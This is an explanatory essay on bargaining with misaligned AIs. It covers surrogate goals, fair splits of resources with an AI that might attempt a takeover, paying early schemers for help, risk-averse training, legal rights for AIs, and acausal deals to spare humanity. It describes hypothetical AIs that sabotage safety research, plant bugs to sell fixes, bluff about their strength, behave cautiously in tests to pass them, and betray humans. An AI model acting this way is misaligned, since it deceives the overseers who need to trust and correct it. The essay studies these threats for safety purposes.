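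A surrogate goal should affect only how a model responds to threats. It should not, for example, lead an agent to waste its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation in which people burn banknotes. To test for such side effects, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from being burned but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the chance that a model would step in by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when it did not. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, while the other methods had little or no effect on such scores.

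These results suggest that developers could build the behaviour into an agent without much damage to the rest of what it does. The models are several generations old, but newer ones should be better at the detection and rewriting steps. The experiment didn't include a threatener who could choose between the two threats, so it can't show that surrogate goals deflect threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. They also note that their models could only give in or refuse. A real target might answer hostile adverts with adverts of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

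### Keeping the option open

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. The agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, is mostly about how people or early AIs could rule out SPIs by mistake. For example, developers worried about misalignment might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans. Developers would have to word it carefully, since an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons could try to use the same exception.

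The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments that would prevent SPIs, fail to suggest SPIs where they would clearly help, or make plain mistakes in reasoning about them. It also wants to persuade AI companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort, and to prepare to hand some of the research to AI assistants. So far its researchers have found models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, though useful for some tasks. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) later explained how to run the tests and which answers count as unambiguously bad. Another post from the Center examined when agents can overcome the three reasons for declining. The Center has also published plans for 2027, which it says may change as it gets more advice from experts.

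The timing of surrogate goals may matter most for developers. If an AI adopts the goal before making demands, it cares whether others carry out threats against the surrogate, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If it makes its demands first, it may already have raised them because it expected that a clash would not harm its principal. A threatener who suspects this has little reason to target the surrogate.

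## Dividing resources with an AI that could lose a conflict

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Some misaligned AIs might be able to seize power from humans but would run a serious risk of failing. Both sides could then do better by sharing money, computing power and other resources than by fighting over them. To apply the policy, humans have to separate the AI's threats from what it would do anyway, choose a fair split, and decide how often to accept anything worse. The AI has to do the same with what humans say they will do to it.

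### Which acts are threats?

If an AI would attempt a takeover even with no hope of influencing anyone, because winning would serve its goals, the takeover isn't a threat. Conflict is therefore the disagreement outcome, and the AI's chance of winning affects its fair share.

Whether the AI would attack depends on what it expects to get if it doesn't. Suppose attempting a takeover is worth 14 units of resources to it on average. If its developers are about to delete it, it has nothing to lose by trying. If they would leave it running with 15 units to spend as it liked, it would do better not to attack. It would then talk about a takeover only to get more than 15, which would be a threat.

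Whether sabotage is a threat also depends on why the AI does it. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical AI in 2028 that secretly spoils safety research, mainly to stop humans from developing tools that could expose it or change its goals. It would do this even if nobody could pay it to stop, so it isn't threatening anyone. But once AIs learn that humans pay to end sabotage, an AI with no other reason to plant bugs may plant some so that it can charge for removing them.

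If an AI threatens sabotage purely for money, humans can use the extortion formula. If it demands 5 units and would lose 2 on average by carrying out the sabotage, because humans might catch it, humans can give in up to 29 per cent of the time. Better monitoring that increased the AI's average loss to 5 would raise the limit to 50 per cent. If the AI could sabotage the work without losing or risking anything, humans should never pay.

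Humans threaten AIs too. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article by Salib and Goldstein (2026), explains why a company would normally delete or retrain a misaligned model. An AI that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals takes up computers that could run one sharing 80 per cent. A company with this motive would replace the model even if the model never found out, so by the same test deletion isn't a threat. Nor is retraining, which changes the AI directly instead of giving it a reason to behave differently. But a company is making a threat if it would happily keep the model and mentions deletion only to get more work out of it. The AI can apply the policy to that threat.

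It may be hard for the AI to tell these companies apart. As Salib and Goldstein point out, if humans could destroy AIs whenever they liked, their offers would look more like threats than bargains. They compare this to the Portuguese Inquisition, which singled out the richest Jewish merchants because it could extort their wealth by threatening them with a trial.

### A worked division

The following numbers are illustrative. Resources total 100 units. A conflict would destroy 30 of them, and the winner would take the other 70. The AI has a 20 per cent chance of winning. If the talks fail, it will attack, because its developers would otherwise delete it.

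- Conflict gives the AI 0.2 × 70 = 14 units on average.
- Conflict gives humans 0.8 × 70 = 56.
- Peace saves 30 units. Splitting them equally adds 15 to each side.
- The fair split is therefore 29 for the AI and 71 for humans.

If both sides value every unit equally, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, Shapley and ROSE methods all give this answer. The table shows how the division changes with the AI's chance of winning.

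| AI's chance of winning | AI's average from conflict | Humans' average from conflict | AI's fair share | Humans' fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 69.3 | 15.7 | 84.3 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 66.5 | 18.5 | 81.5 |
| 20% | 14 | 56 | 29 | 71 |
| 50% | 35 | 35 | 50 | 50 |

*Agenda*, an essay on what it would take to trade with partly misaligned AIs, uses a simpler rule in its examples: the AI asks for a share of resources equal to its chance of taking over the world. An AI with a 20 per cent chance offers not to try if its developers agree not to delete it and to give it 20 per cent of the resources. An AI with a 99.9 per cent chance asks for 99.9 per cent. In the illustration, an 80/20 split would leave the AI 6 units better off than conflict would, and humans 24 units better off.

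Both rules reward the AI for its power to harm. An AI that did no useful work would still get 20 or 29 units. The equal split also rewards it for the damage a war would do, so even an AI with a 1 per cent chance of winning gets nearly 16. Humans might therefore prefer the simpler rule, but they would have to explain why they should keep four fifths of what both sides save by not fighting.

The calculation also assumes that humans care only about their average share. If the AI would kill everyone after winning, humans might consider defeat as bad as losing another 100 units. Conflict would then be worth only 36 to them, and splitting the saving equally would give the AI 39 units instead of 29. The AI would have done nothing to deserve the extra 10 units, which it would get only because humans are more afraid of losing. Humans could reasonably insist on dividing the resources as though defeat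 left them with nothing, especially since an AI that profits from human fear has a reason to increase it.

### If the AI demands more

Suppose the AI demands 40 units and says it will attack if it doesn't get them. It gets 29 from the fair deal, 40 if humans yield and 14 if they refuse, so the limit is

(29 − 14) / (40 − 14) = 15/26

or about 58 per cent. To make the demand unprofitable, humans would have to risk a conflict slightly more than 42 per cent of the time.

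If the AI made the demand anyway, humans would average about 58.3 units at the limit, compared with 60 if they always yielded and 56 if they always refused. Relative to always yielding, the policy loses less than 2 units against an AI that ignores it and gains 11 when an AI accepts the fair split because of it. It raises humans' average share if more than about 13 per cent of the AIs that would otherwise demand 40 would respond to it.

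But the policy also gives humans about an 8 per cent chance of losing everything, which they could avoid by yielding. If they consider defeat as bad as losing another 100 units, they average only about 50 units when an AI ignores the policy. The policy would then have to deter nearly half of these AIs to be worth adopting. Humans would need good evidence that the particular AI they faced was likely enough to be deterred, because they might not survive to correct a mistake.

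It is also unclear who could carry out the policy. Several governments and companies would have to agree on the odds, let a random number decide whether to risk a war, and stand by the result. A minister who has to refuse a ransom because of a lottery draw faces an easier choice, because only one hostage is at risk. An AI that knew how people make such decisions might expect the governments and companies to back down.

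A deal that leaves some resources unused may be better. An AI that thinks humans deserve no more than 60 units might accept 28 for itself and 60 for them, leaving 12 unused. Yudkowsky's 2013 rule allows this deal because the AI would get less than its fair share of 29. Both sides would also get more than if humans accepted the original demand half the time, which would give the AI an average of 27 and humans 58.

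An AI can use the policy against a low offer. Suppose humans offer it 15 units. An AI that considered only this case would accept, because it expects 14 from conflict. An AI that considers 29 fair could instead accept just under 15/29 of the time, or about 52 per cent, so that humans average less than the 71 they would have kept by offering 29. Humans who plan to offer the least that an AI could rationally accept should therefore consider whether it will bargain this way.

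### Bluffing about strength

If the AI's true chance of winning is 5 per cent, its fair share is 18.5 units. If it persuades humans that the chance is 20 per cent, it gains another 10.5 units. Humans have the opposite incentive, because they keep an extra 0.7 units for each percentage point by which the AI underestimates its chances.

Honest mistakes about who would win can be worse than bluffs. Suppose the AI believes it would win half the time, and humans believe it would win only 5 per cent of the time. The AI then expects 35 units from conflict and humans expect 66.5. These add up to 101.5, but there are only 100 units to divide, so no peaceful division can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

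An AI that is too weak to gain from attacking has a particularly strong reason to exaggerate its chance of winning. Suppose an AI would get 2 units by staying quiet, so that it would attack only if its chance of winning were above about 3 per cent. Just above that point, it could claim about 17 units under the equal split. If its chance were slightly lower, it could claim only the 2 units it already had, because any talk of attacking would be a threat. Humans can make this bluff harder by treating quiet AIs better. An AI that could keep 7 units without a deal would have to convince them that its chance of winning was above 10 per cent.

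In one example in *Agenda*, the developers reveal defences that the AI hadn't accounted for, which reduces both its chance of winning, from 20 per cent to 5, and its share. But an AI that learns about the defences may find a way around them, and developers who learn the AI's plan can block it. To protect both sides, *Agenda* suggests a "negotiation box". Each side sends a trusted AI delegate into a secure system, where the delegates compare secrets and agree on terms. The system then publishes the terms and wipes the delegates' memories.

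The essay acknowledges that the terms can reveal information. Anyone who knows the rule can work out from a share of 18.5 that the delegates put the AI's chance at 5 per cent. The delegates also need a way to estimate that chance, and nobody can test a takeover plan by running it. The box could stop either side from exploiting a secret, but it couldn't correct a bad estimate.

### Making cooperation cheap

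Humans would have less to lose from these bluffs if the AI didn't want very much. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Such an AI would prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its developers should still try to give it the right goals, but the training is meant to help if they fail.

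The paper's main example is an AI with an even chance of taking over the universe. If it values all resources equally, it won't cooperate for less than half of them. But suppose its utility from a wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This rises quickly at first and never goes above 1. To the AI, $394 is worth about 0.981, and the whole universe is worth no more than 1. If the AI thinks humans are 51 per cent likely to keep their promise, an offer of about $394 is enough, since 0.51 × 0.981 is slightly more than 0.5. Humans could pay this as a wage of around 10 cents a day.

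With a 20 per cent chance of winning, as in the illustration, the same AI would cooperate for about $50. If it became powerful enough to win half the time, it would get only about $344 more, whereas the same increase in power would let an AI that valued all resources equally demand another 30 per cent of the universe. The payment still rewards the power to harm, but the reward is too small to make bluffing or gaining power worth much.

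How much the developers would have to offer depends mostly on how likely the AI thinks it is to win a conflict, compared with how likely it thinks it is to receive what it was offered. If it thought it had a 50 per cent chance of winning but only a 49 per cent chance of receiving what it was offered, no offer would be enough. For the same reason, a criminal or a rival AI couldn't outbid the developers with a larger offer that the AI thought was less likely to be honoured.

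Developers wouldn't have to get the AI's level of caution exactly right. Even with an AI 10,000 times less cautious, the price would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which the paper considers affordable for a very capable worker. But an AI that was too cautious, caring almost entirely about getting its first few dollars, might choose a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 over working for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

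These figures are the least an AI would accept, not a fair split. An AI that settles for $50 spares humans a war and receives almost none of the benefit. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum, partly in case developers have misjudged the AI and partly because the AI's own welfare may matter morally. If the AI turns out to be well-meaning, generosity costs humans little, since the AI will probably spend the money on things humans value.

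The main doubt is whether an AI that is cautious about small gambles would also be cautious about trying to seize power. The paper suggests training an AI on prizes below $1,000 and testing it on prizes of up to $100,000. Its first experiments with language models were encouraging. But $100,000 is far less than the whole universe, and an AI that already wanted power might behave cautiously in the tests to pass them.

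### Paying for help

Redwood Research focuses on AIs that arrive too early to have more than about a 1 per cent chance of taking over. Such an AI expects a more capable model to replace it soon. It could quietly help its successor to seize power, but the successor might not share its goals or repay it. It could try to shape the successor's goals, but it would have to work in secret, and its own developers failed to give it the goals they wanted even though they could work openly. Humans are easier to bargain with than the successor because they already exist and can discuss terms.

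Redwood Research suggests paying such an AI to help make later ones safe. The AI could show how it hides its reasoning, report weaknesses in the company's security, or contribute useful research ideas. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until humans had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its word. The foundation could then spend it as the AI wished, as long as this did no harm.

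Help of this kind creates extra value that humans and the AI can divide. Suppose humans expect a later AI to take everything with a probability of 30 per cent, and the early AI's help would reduce this to 20 per cent. If total resources are 100 units, the help is worth 10 units to humans on average. If the AI would get nothing without a deal, an equal split of the gain gives it 5 units. Its share would grow if its help were more useful, but becoming more dangerous would not increase it.

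Redwood Research's list also includes paying the AI to stop sabotaging research and not to attempt a takeover, but these payments would reward it for not doing harm that it could otherwise do. Paying for a report of a security flaw may do the same if the AI created the flaw itself. Humans could pay generously for reports of flaws in code that the AI never touched and nothing for reports of flaws in its own work. This would remove the reason to plant flaws, but an AI that had already planted some would have no reason to confess. A small fixed reward for confessing, regardless of how much damage the flaw could do, might be a reasonable compromise.

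### Trade instead of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein want to change the law so that AIs can earn things by ordinary trade. They start with a game in which humans and AIs can each either try to permanently disable the other or leave the other alone. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

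Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither did. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A treaty not to fight isn't credible, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

Another proposal is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. This could work if humans gave up enough to make obedience worth 1,500 to the AI and still kept 3,500. But it fails if a one-sided attack pays 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so 3,999 isn't enough for both. Every improvement for the AI also leaves humans with less, which gives them a reason to withdraw the right later.

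Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing power. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides gain from it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Humans pay for goods and services, so the AI earns more by being useful.

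The model leaves out the chance that trade will end. With these numbers, if that chance is greater than 0.06 per cent after each trade, the expected total never reaches 5,000, and a successful surprise attack yields more. Salib and Goldstein note that they ignore discounting (giving less weight to later gains) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true only if the discount is very small. Larger gains from each trade would make peace more robust.

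Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome. An AI that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by offering to trade. The new rights make peace possible, but each side has to believe that the other will choose it.

There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for a long time have less religious violence, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these people could hope to disable the other side permanently and take everything it owned. It might take much more trade to keep an AI with that option peaceful.

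### Can humans keep their promises?

All of these proposals work only if the AI believes that humans will hand over what they promise. In the illustration, conflict is worth 14 units to the AI and the fair split is worth 29, so the AI prefers the deal only if it thinks the chance that humans will keep their promise is above about 48 per cent. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, humans would have to promise 58 units to make the deal worth 29. An AI may also doubt a larger promise more, because humans would gain more by breaking it.

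An AI has good reasons to doubt an offer of payment. It can't own property or enforce a contract under current law, and a future government might confiscate anything held on its behalf. The people negotiating with it may have no authority to promise what it wants. *Agenda* points out that no single company can commit the resources of civilisation. Developers also control much of what an AI sees and often test models with invented situations, so the offer could be another test to make it reveal itself.

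Humans could make the promise more believable in several ways. Redwood Research recommends paying an AI immediately when it can demonstrate its help immediately, which would also build a record for later AIs to examine. The foundation would let an AI rely on trustees instead of the company that might want to delete it. Companies could also use a special marker only in messages to the AI that contain no lies. Small payments help too, because humans can make them repeatedly and have little to gain by cheating. But a record of paying 10 cents a day is weak evidence that humans would hand over 29 per cent of everything.

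Power may also shift after the deal. If the AI's chance of winning will soon rise from 20 per cent to 60, its fair share will rise from 29 units to 57, leaving humans 43. If humans expect the AI to insist on a new deal at that point, they do better to fight now and get 56 on average. The AI could promise never to renegotiate, but it would later have a good reason to break the promise. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the ancient historian who explained why Sparta went to war with a rising Athens. They hope that the growing gains from trade would outweigh the incentive to fight. Humans could also make the deal depend on limits to the AI's computing power or access, so that its chance of winning can't rise much.

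### Can humans tell what they are buying?

Humans can immediately check some kinds of help, such as a working demonstration of a security flaw, but they can't easily check whether an AI has done its best on safety research or revealed all its plans for a takeover. An AI might reveal a weak plan, collect its reward and keep a better plan secret.

*Risk-Averse AIs* suggests delaying payment until humans can judge the work, closely examining a random sample of it, or having a different AI argue against the results. If the cautious AI discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a five-year delay raises its price from $394 to about $633. These methods work better on an AI that is satisfied by modest payments, since one that wants the whole universe may accept a high risk of losing its wages.

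The AI may also lack stable aims. *Agenda* notes that a language model might be better described as a system that can produce many characters than as a single agent. A character that agrees to a deal in one conversation may not appear in the next. Redwood Research thinks the best remedy is probably to train the model on documents about the deal, so that the information is available in every conversation, but says it is unclear how well this would work.

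This uncertainty should affect what humans bargain for. A model can provide evidence of a hidden plan in a single conversation, and humans can reward it for that evidence even if it behaves differently the next day. A promise not to take over is much less valuable, because every copy of the model would have to keep it in situations where humans may not be watching. Humans should therefore not relax their monitoring or security just because an AI has promised to behave.

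### Will payment encourage AIs to look dangerous?

If humans pay AIs that admit to dangerous plans, a harmless AI may claim to have one. Redwood Research would pay only AIs that really are scheming and can help. This would exclude most impostors if humans could tell the difference, but an honest AI would also earn less than one that had been plotting against its developers. *Agenda* accepts that humans must reward sincere bargaining without making it profitable to invent threats, but doesn't claim to know how.

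Humans can avoid part of the problem by paying AIs regardless of whether they are dangerous. Under the basic arrangement in *Risk-Averse AIs*, every AI gets a wage as long as it follows instructions and humans don't catch it doing anything suspicious, so pretending to be a schemer wouldn't raise an AI's wage. Humans could also reward discoveries that any AI might make, such as a flaw in another model's code, according to how useful they were. They would still need to reward confessions, but the reward could be small enough that inventing a plot wouldn't be worth the risk of losing the wage.

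An AI doesn't choose to be misaligned before its developers train it, so paying it afterwards can't have tempted it to become misaligned. Payment can tempt an existing AI to exaggerate, and it can affect later AIs that learn about the deal during training. According to *Agenda*, better safety work also makes deals cheaper, because an AI with little chance of winning a conflict can't ask for much. A company that has to pay for these deals itself therefore has a financial reason to build safer AIs.

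That reason no longer holds if the company can make everyone else bear the losses. Suppose developers create five dangerous AIs, one after another, and each receives 29 per cent of whatever humans have left. Humans end up with about 18 per cent of what they started with, even though every deal was better than a war. To avoid this, an early deal has to secure help in preventing the next dangerous AI, or humans have to stop building AIs that can make such demands.

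## Dividing resources with an AI that is sure to win

An AI that is certain to win a conflict gains very little from peace, whereas one with a 20 per cent chance of winning gains a lot. Suppose resources again total 100 units, a conflict would destroy 1 of them, and the AI would take the other 99. Peace saves 1 unit, so splitting the saving equally gives the AI 99.5 units and humans 0.5.

If the AI offers humans 0.2 units instead, it keeps 99.8 if they accept and gets 99 if they refuse. By the formula, they can accept up to 62.5 per cent of the time without the AI gaining from the low offer. But even if they were certain to refuse, the AI would end up only half a unit worse off than if it had made the fair offer. The AI can also lower the fair share by preparing. If it finds a way to win that destroys only 0.1 units, humans' fair share falls to 0.05. If it can win without losing anything,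 the policy is useless, because a refusal takes nothing from the AI.

### Why good decision theory doesn't make an AI generous

Some people who know about LDT hope that a victorious AI would leave humans a few stars anyway, because LDT agents are good at cooperating. Nate Soares of MIRI argues against this in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). His usual example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. To give humans their best chance, he supposes that they have locked it in a box and will release it in return for half the universe. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

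1. An LDT agent cooperates when this gets it more of what it wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates with an opponent who will cooperate only if it does. If the opponent is a rock with the word "cooperate" on it, the agent defects, because the rock will do the same either way.
2. The AI therefore has a reason to hand over half the universe only if humans would have kept it locked up had it been going to cheat.
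3. Humans can't tell whether it will cheat. They look at its code, guess that there is a 50 per cent chance it will pay, and release it because a quarter of the universe on average sounds better than they can expect from the next AI. Any AI that looks the same to them gets out by the same reasoning, and the ones that cheat keep twice as much.
4. People who understood an AI's mind well enough to be sure it would pay could probably build one that shared their goals, and then they wouldn't need the bargain.

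Humans are like the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, except that they can't detect lies. An AI outside the box is in an even stronger position, since it doesn't need anyone to release it.

Wanting a good reputation with other powerful agents, such as aliens it may meet later, may not be enough to make an AI keep its word to humans. Soares thinks the AI could hide something like a password in a part of its mind that humans don't understand. An alien superintelligence could read the password and see that the AI cheats only those who can't read it. The AI could then betray humans and still trade with the aliens.

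He also thinks the locked box is unrealistic. A superintelligent AI would manipulate whoever held the key, or its developers would release it because a competitor was close behind. Even if they held out, they would have to tell the AI exactly what to do with their half of the universe, and nobody knows how to specify that.

### Half the universe or a single star

Most of this argument is about whether an AI would give up a very large share of the universe. A paperclip maximiser would need an enormous reason to give up half the universe, but it might need only a small one to give up a star. Soares puts one star system at about 1 part in 2⁷⁵ of what an AI starting from Earth could reach, which implies about 38 billion trillion stars. Giving up a star might therefore be worthwhile for the AI even if there were only about a 1 in 2⁷⁵ chance that humans had made its release depend on whether it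 would do so.

Soares thinks a superintelligence could become confident enough to refuse. It would need evidence as strong as 75 coin tosses all landing the same way, which it might get by studying human brains and its captors' mistakes. He is more hesitant about an AI whose goals need only limited resources, since the last star would be worth little to it. He also accepts that an AI might store scans of human brains in case aliens want to buy them, but he thinks this would rely on the aliens' kindness, not on the AI's decision theory.

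In the discussion under the post, one reader agreed that decision theory gives an AI no reason to hand over a large share, but thought Soares had not ruled out a share between a millionth and a trillionth. Even a trillionth would matter a lot to humans, since on his estimate it comes to about 38 billion reachable stars, or more than four for everyone alive today.

### Paying from the worlds where humans succeed

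In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi looks for a way to buy a small share. Soares had already rejected a plan in which humans get half the universe from an AI and use some of it to reward simulated copies of that AI for having been generous. If the reward were 1 per cent of the universe, the AI would end up with 51 per cent by cooperating and 100 per cent by refusing. Matolcsi's plan asks for only one planet, and the payment comes from possible worlds in which humans succeeded in building an AI that shares their goals. It works like this:

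1. After settling much of the universe, these successful humans simulate many civilisations that are about to build advanced AI.
2. When a misaligned AI takes over one of the simulated worlds, they watch what it does. It may prevent rival AIs from arising, but otherwise it should leave people alone and bind itself to let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
3. It must do this before it becomes capable of finding out whether its world is real.
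4. If it complies, it gets ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or tests its world first, it gets at best a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over the real Earth can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. If it spares humans, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. It therefore does better to comply if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Once it has bound itself to comply, it is free to take the rest of the universe.

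Despite his title, Matolcsi says his proposal involves no trick. People in lucky worlds would give up resources to save people in unlucky ones. This is a form of acausal trade, in which parties that can't affect or contact each other do their part because each predicts that the other will too.

Soares argued that an AI would recognise the real world, because no simulation could match its computing power or fake details such as how stock markets respond to an AI's trades. Matolcsi replies that this is true of simulations we could run today, but not of those a civilisation spanning galaxies could run to fool a young AI. If necessary, such a civilisation could let life evolve on an actual planet and watch it from a distance.

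### What it would cost

The AI would lose little by giving up the planet itself, but keeping Earth habitable may slow the AI down, since it could otherwise turn all of Earth into a factory for spacecraft. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that about one five-billionth of the reachable universe moves permanently out of reach each year. Allowing for aliens who might claim territory first, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would reduce what the AI gets by at most one part in 100 million. He thinks people could fairly easily raise around one part in 10 million of humanity's resources to compensate the AI for the delay.

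Whether this is enough depends on how often humans succeed. If the delay loses the AI one part in 100 million and humans give it one part in 10 million, humans must succeed in more than about 9 per cent of the relevant worlds for the trade to benefit the AI. If the delay loses it only the amount Ord calculated, they must succeed in about 0.2 per cent. Matolcsi gives no figure for humanity's chances, but thinks they would have to be astronomically low for the idea to fail, since successful humans could always give more.

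The same estimates affect what humans could get by resisting. Suppose they could delay an AI for a year before losing. At Matolcsi's upper figure, peace would save the AI one in every 100 million stars, and an even split of those would give humans about 190 trillion. But if leaving humans alive on Earth would also delay the AI by a year, peace would save it nothing, so there would be nothing to split.

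Soares thought humans might succeed in far fewer worlds than our own uncertainty suggests. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches with different outcomes. We might give ourselves a 20 per cent chance because we don't know how hard the problem is, even though its difficulty is already settled and almost every branch will end the same way. If success required 75 lucky coin tosses, the humans who survived could trade away everything they owned and still not get a single star for those in the branches that failed.

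Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied in the discussion of Matolcsi's post that this was hard to reconcile with Soares's own career. If Soares's work lowers the risk of disaster by even 1 in 10 billion, and one chance event decided whether someone like him was born, then humans must succeed in far more than 1 branch in 2⁷⁵. Soares answered that he had mainly meant people in the last moments before an AI kills them. He agreed that 75 lucky events starting 50 years earlier would very likely be enough to save humanity. But people in branches that split off that long ago would have many more doomed worlds to rescue and less reason to care about ours. Greenblatt's argument makes 1 in 2⁷⁵ implausible, but it doesn't rule out 1 in 10 billion, and at that rate of success humans would have too little to compensate an AI for a year's delay.

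### An offer or a threat?

An LDT agent that refuses threats might refuse this proposal too, but Matolcsi designed it to be an offer. An AI that wants paperclips loses nothing when humans in another world run simulations, and it gains ten planets' worth of paperclips if it complies. The proposal does seem to be an offer by the test used earlier for telling threats from hard bargains, since humans would only be withholding a gain if the AI refused.

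The answer changes if the AI cares about what its copies experience. Soares considered a plan to run a huge number of copies of such an AI and make them miserable unless it had handed over half the universe. He called this a threat, and thought that an LDT agent would ignore it unless humans would punish the copies even after learning that the punishment achieved nothing. The extortion formula is consistent with his view. If carrying out the punishment would use up a thousandth of the resources humans demanded, the AI could give in at most about 0.1 per cent of the time without making the threat profitable.

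One part of Matolcsi's proposal comes close to a threat. For an AI that wants only to survive, he suggested guaranteeing its survival if it hands power to a successor that shares human goals, giving it a 50 per cent chance if it only spares people, and at most 25 per cent if it harms them. He wanted the AI to be better off for having existed in every case, partly so that it wouldn't regard the deal as a threat. But an AI that cares about the average fate of its copies would be worse off if humans created many copies and shut most of them down. Greenblatt agreed that simulating this kind of AI could be a threat, and added that anyone else could manipulate it in the same way. Matolcsi accepted that this part of the plan was less likely to work.

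Soares and Greenblatt thought the number of simulations shouldn't matter to an AI that cares about the outside world. It would compare the planets it gives up in some worlds with the planets it gets in others, and humans could use any reliable method to predict its choice before rewarding it. Matolcsi largely agreed, but wanted to run the simulations anyway in case the first AI to take over has a cruder decision theory.

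If the proposal is an offer, humans have something to withhold and can use the policy to bargain over how many planets to give the AI. Suppose humans succeed in half of the relevant worlds, the AI gives up 1 planet by sparing Earth, and humans would give up to 21 in return. If they agree on 11, each side gains 10. If the AI demands 16, it gains 15 when humans agree and nothing when they refuse, so humans can agree slightly less than two times in three, which keeps its average gain below 10. But this would risk the lives of everyone on Earth in the worlds where humans lose, so they might reasonably prefer to give more than 11.

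### Would the survivors pay?

Humans who survived would no longer need the deal. Soares suspected that they would rather spend their resources on themselves, because he thought one large flourishing universe was worth more than two small ones. Matolcsi found this hard to reconcile with Soares's warnings that AI will kill people's children. He thought many people would gladly give up a few planets to save their families in another world, and that they could do this with their own share even if everyone else objected. He promised to do so himself and published the proposal partly so that a future AI would read it and take the possibility seriously.

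Wei Dai doubted that such a promise means anything, since nothing we do today can bind people in the distant future. He compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever becomes rich. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult might well honour the vow if it cost him only one part in 100 million of his money. Dai thought this underestimated what we would be giving up. Extra money matters less to us as we get richer, partly because we run out of useful ways to spend it, but people who want to fill the universe with as much good as possible would have a use for every planet.

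But an AI can accept the deal without being certain that humans would keep their promise. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that successful humans would run the simulations but not hand over the planets, ten promised planets are worth five to it. It should then comply if it puts the chance of being in a simulation above 1 in 6, instead of 1 in 11. Humans may therefore have to promise more planets to an AI that doubts them. After the discussion, Matolcsi weakened his promise, saying that he would support the plan and help to pay for it if nobody had found a serious new objection by then.

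Greenblatt suggested a reason to give resources to AIs in return for sparing people that doesn't depend on generosity. Three planets might each face an independent 50 per cent chance of losing to an AI. If their inhabitants all agree that any winners will give resources to the AIs on the losing planets to spare people there, each planet's chance of destruction falls to 12.5 per cent. An agent that follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its fate would keep this agreement even after winning.

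Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large throat tumour who wants to buy health insurance. More capable civilisations could work out that they were in little danger, so they would have no reason to join the insurance scheme. Greenblatt answered that people would want to join at the age of ten, before they knew whether they would smoke. Soares also worried that civilisations as badly prepared as ours would nearly all fail together, leaving too few winners to compensate the rest. This seems the more serious objection, because insurance can't work when nearly everyone insured suffers the loss.

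### Rival simulators

An AI that takes simulations seriously has to consider who else might be running them. Soares pointed out that a simulator might just as well reward the AI for making corkscrews, or for being good at pursuing its own goals. Matolcsi thought that successful humans were the most obvious candidates to simulate Earth at this point in history. Others might too, but few would care as much about what happened to this planet. A human might give up ten planets to save one, while an AI that valued all planets equally would never make that trade, so it would struggle to outbid humans.

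A commenter described a more worrying AI, which could run its own simulations after winning to make its younger self confident that it can safely ignore humans. It would have far more resources than humans, so it could run more simulations than they could. The commenter expected the result to look like ordinary bargaining. If two people might fight over a pie and one has only a small chance of winning, that person can expect a share roughly proportional to that chance, however many simulations they threaten to run. If humanity's chance is small enough, it might get a billion years or only an hour.

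This objection seems right about the number of simulations, since each side can respond to the other's simulations by running more of its own. But the offer still has value, because the planets that successful humans hand over are real. Greenblatt accepted that humans could get only a share in proportion to their chances, but thought this might be enough. He cautiously guessed that evolved life controls 1 per cent of all resources and spends a millionth of that on saving civilisations like ours. That comes to one part in 100 million of all resources, which is only just enough to cover Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay, but is 50 times Ord's figure.

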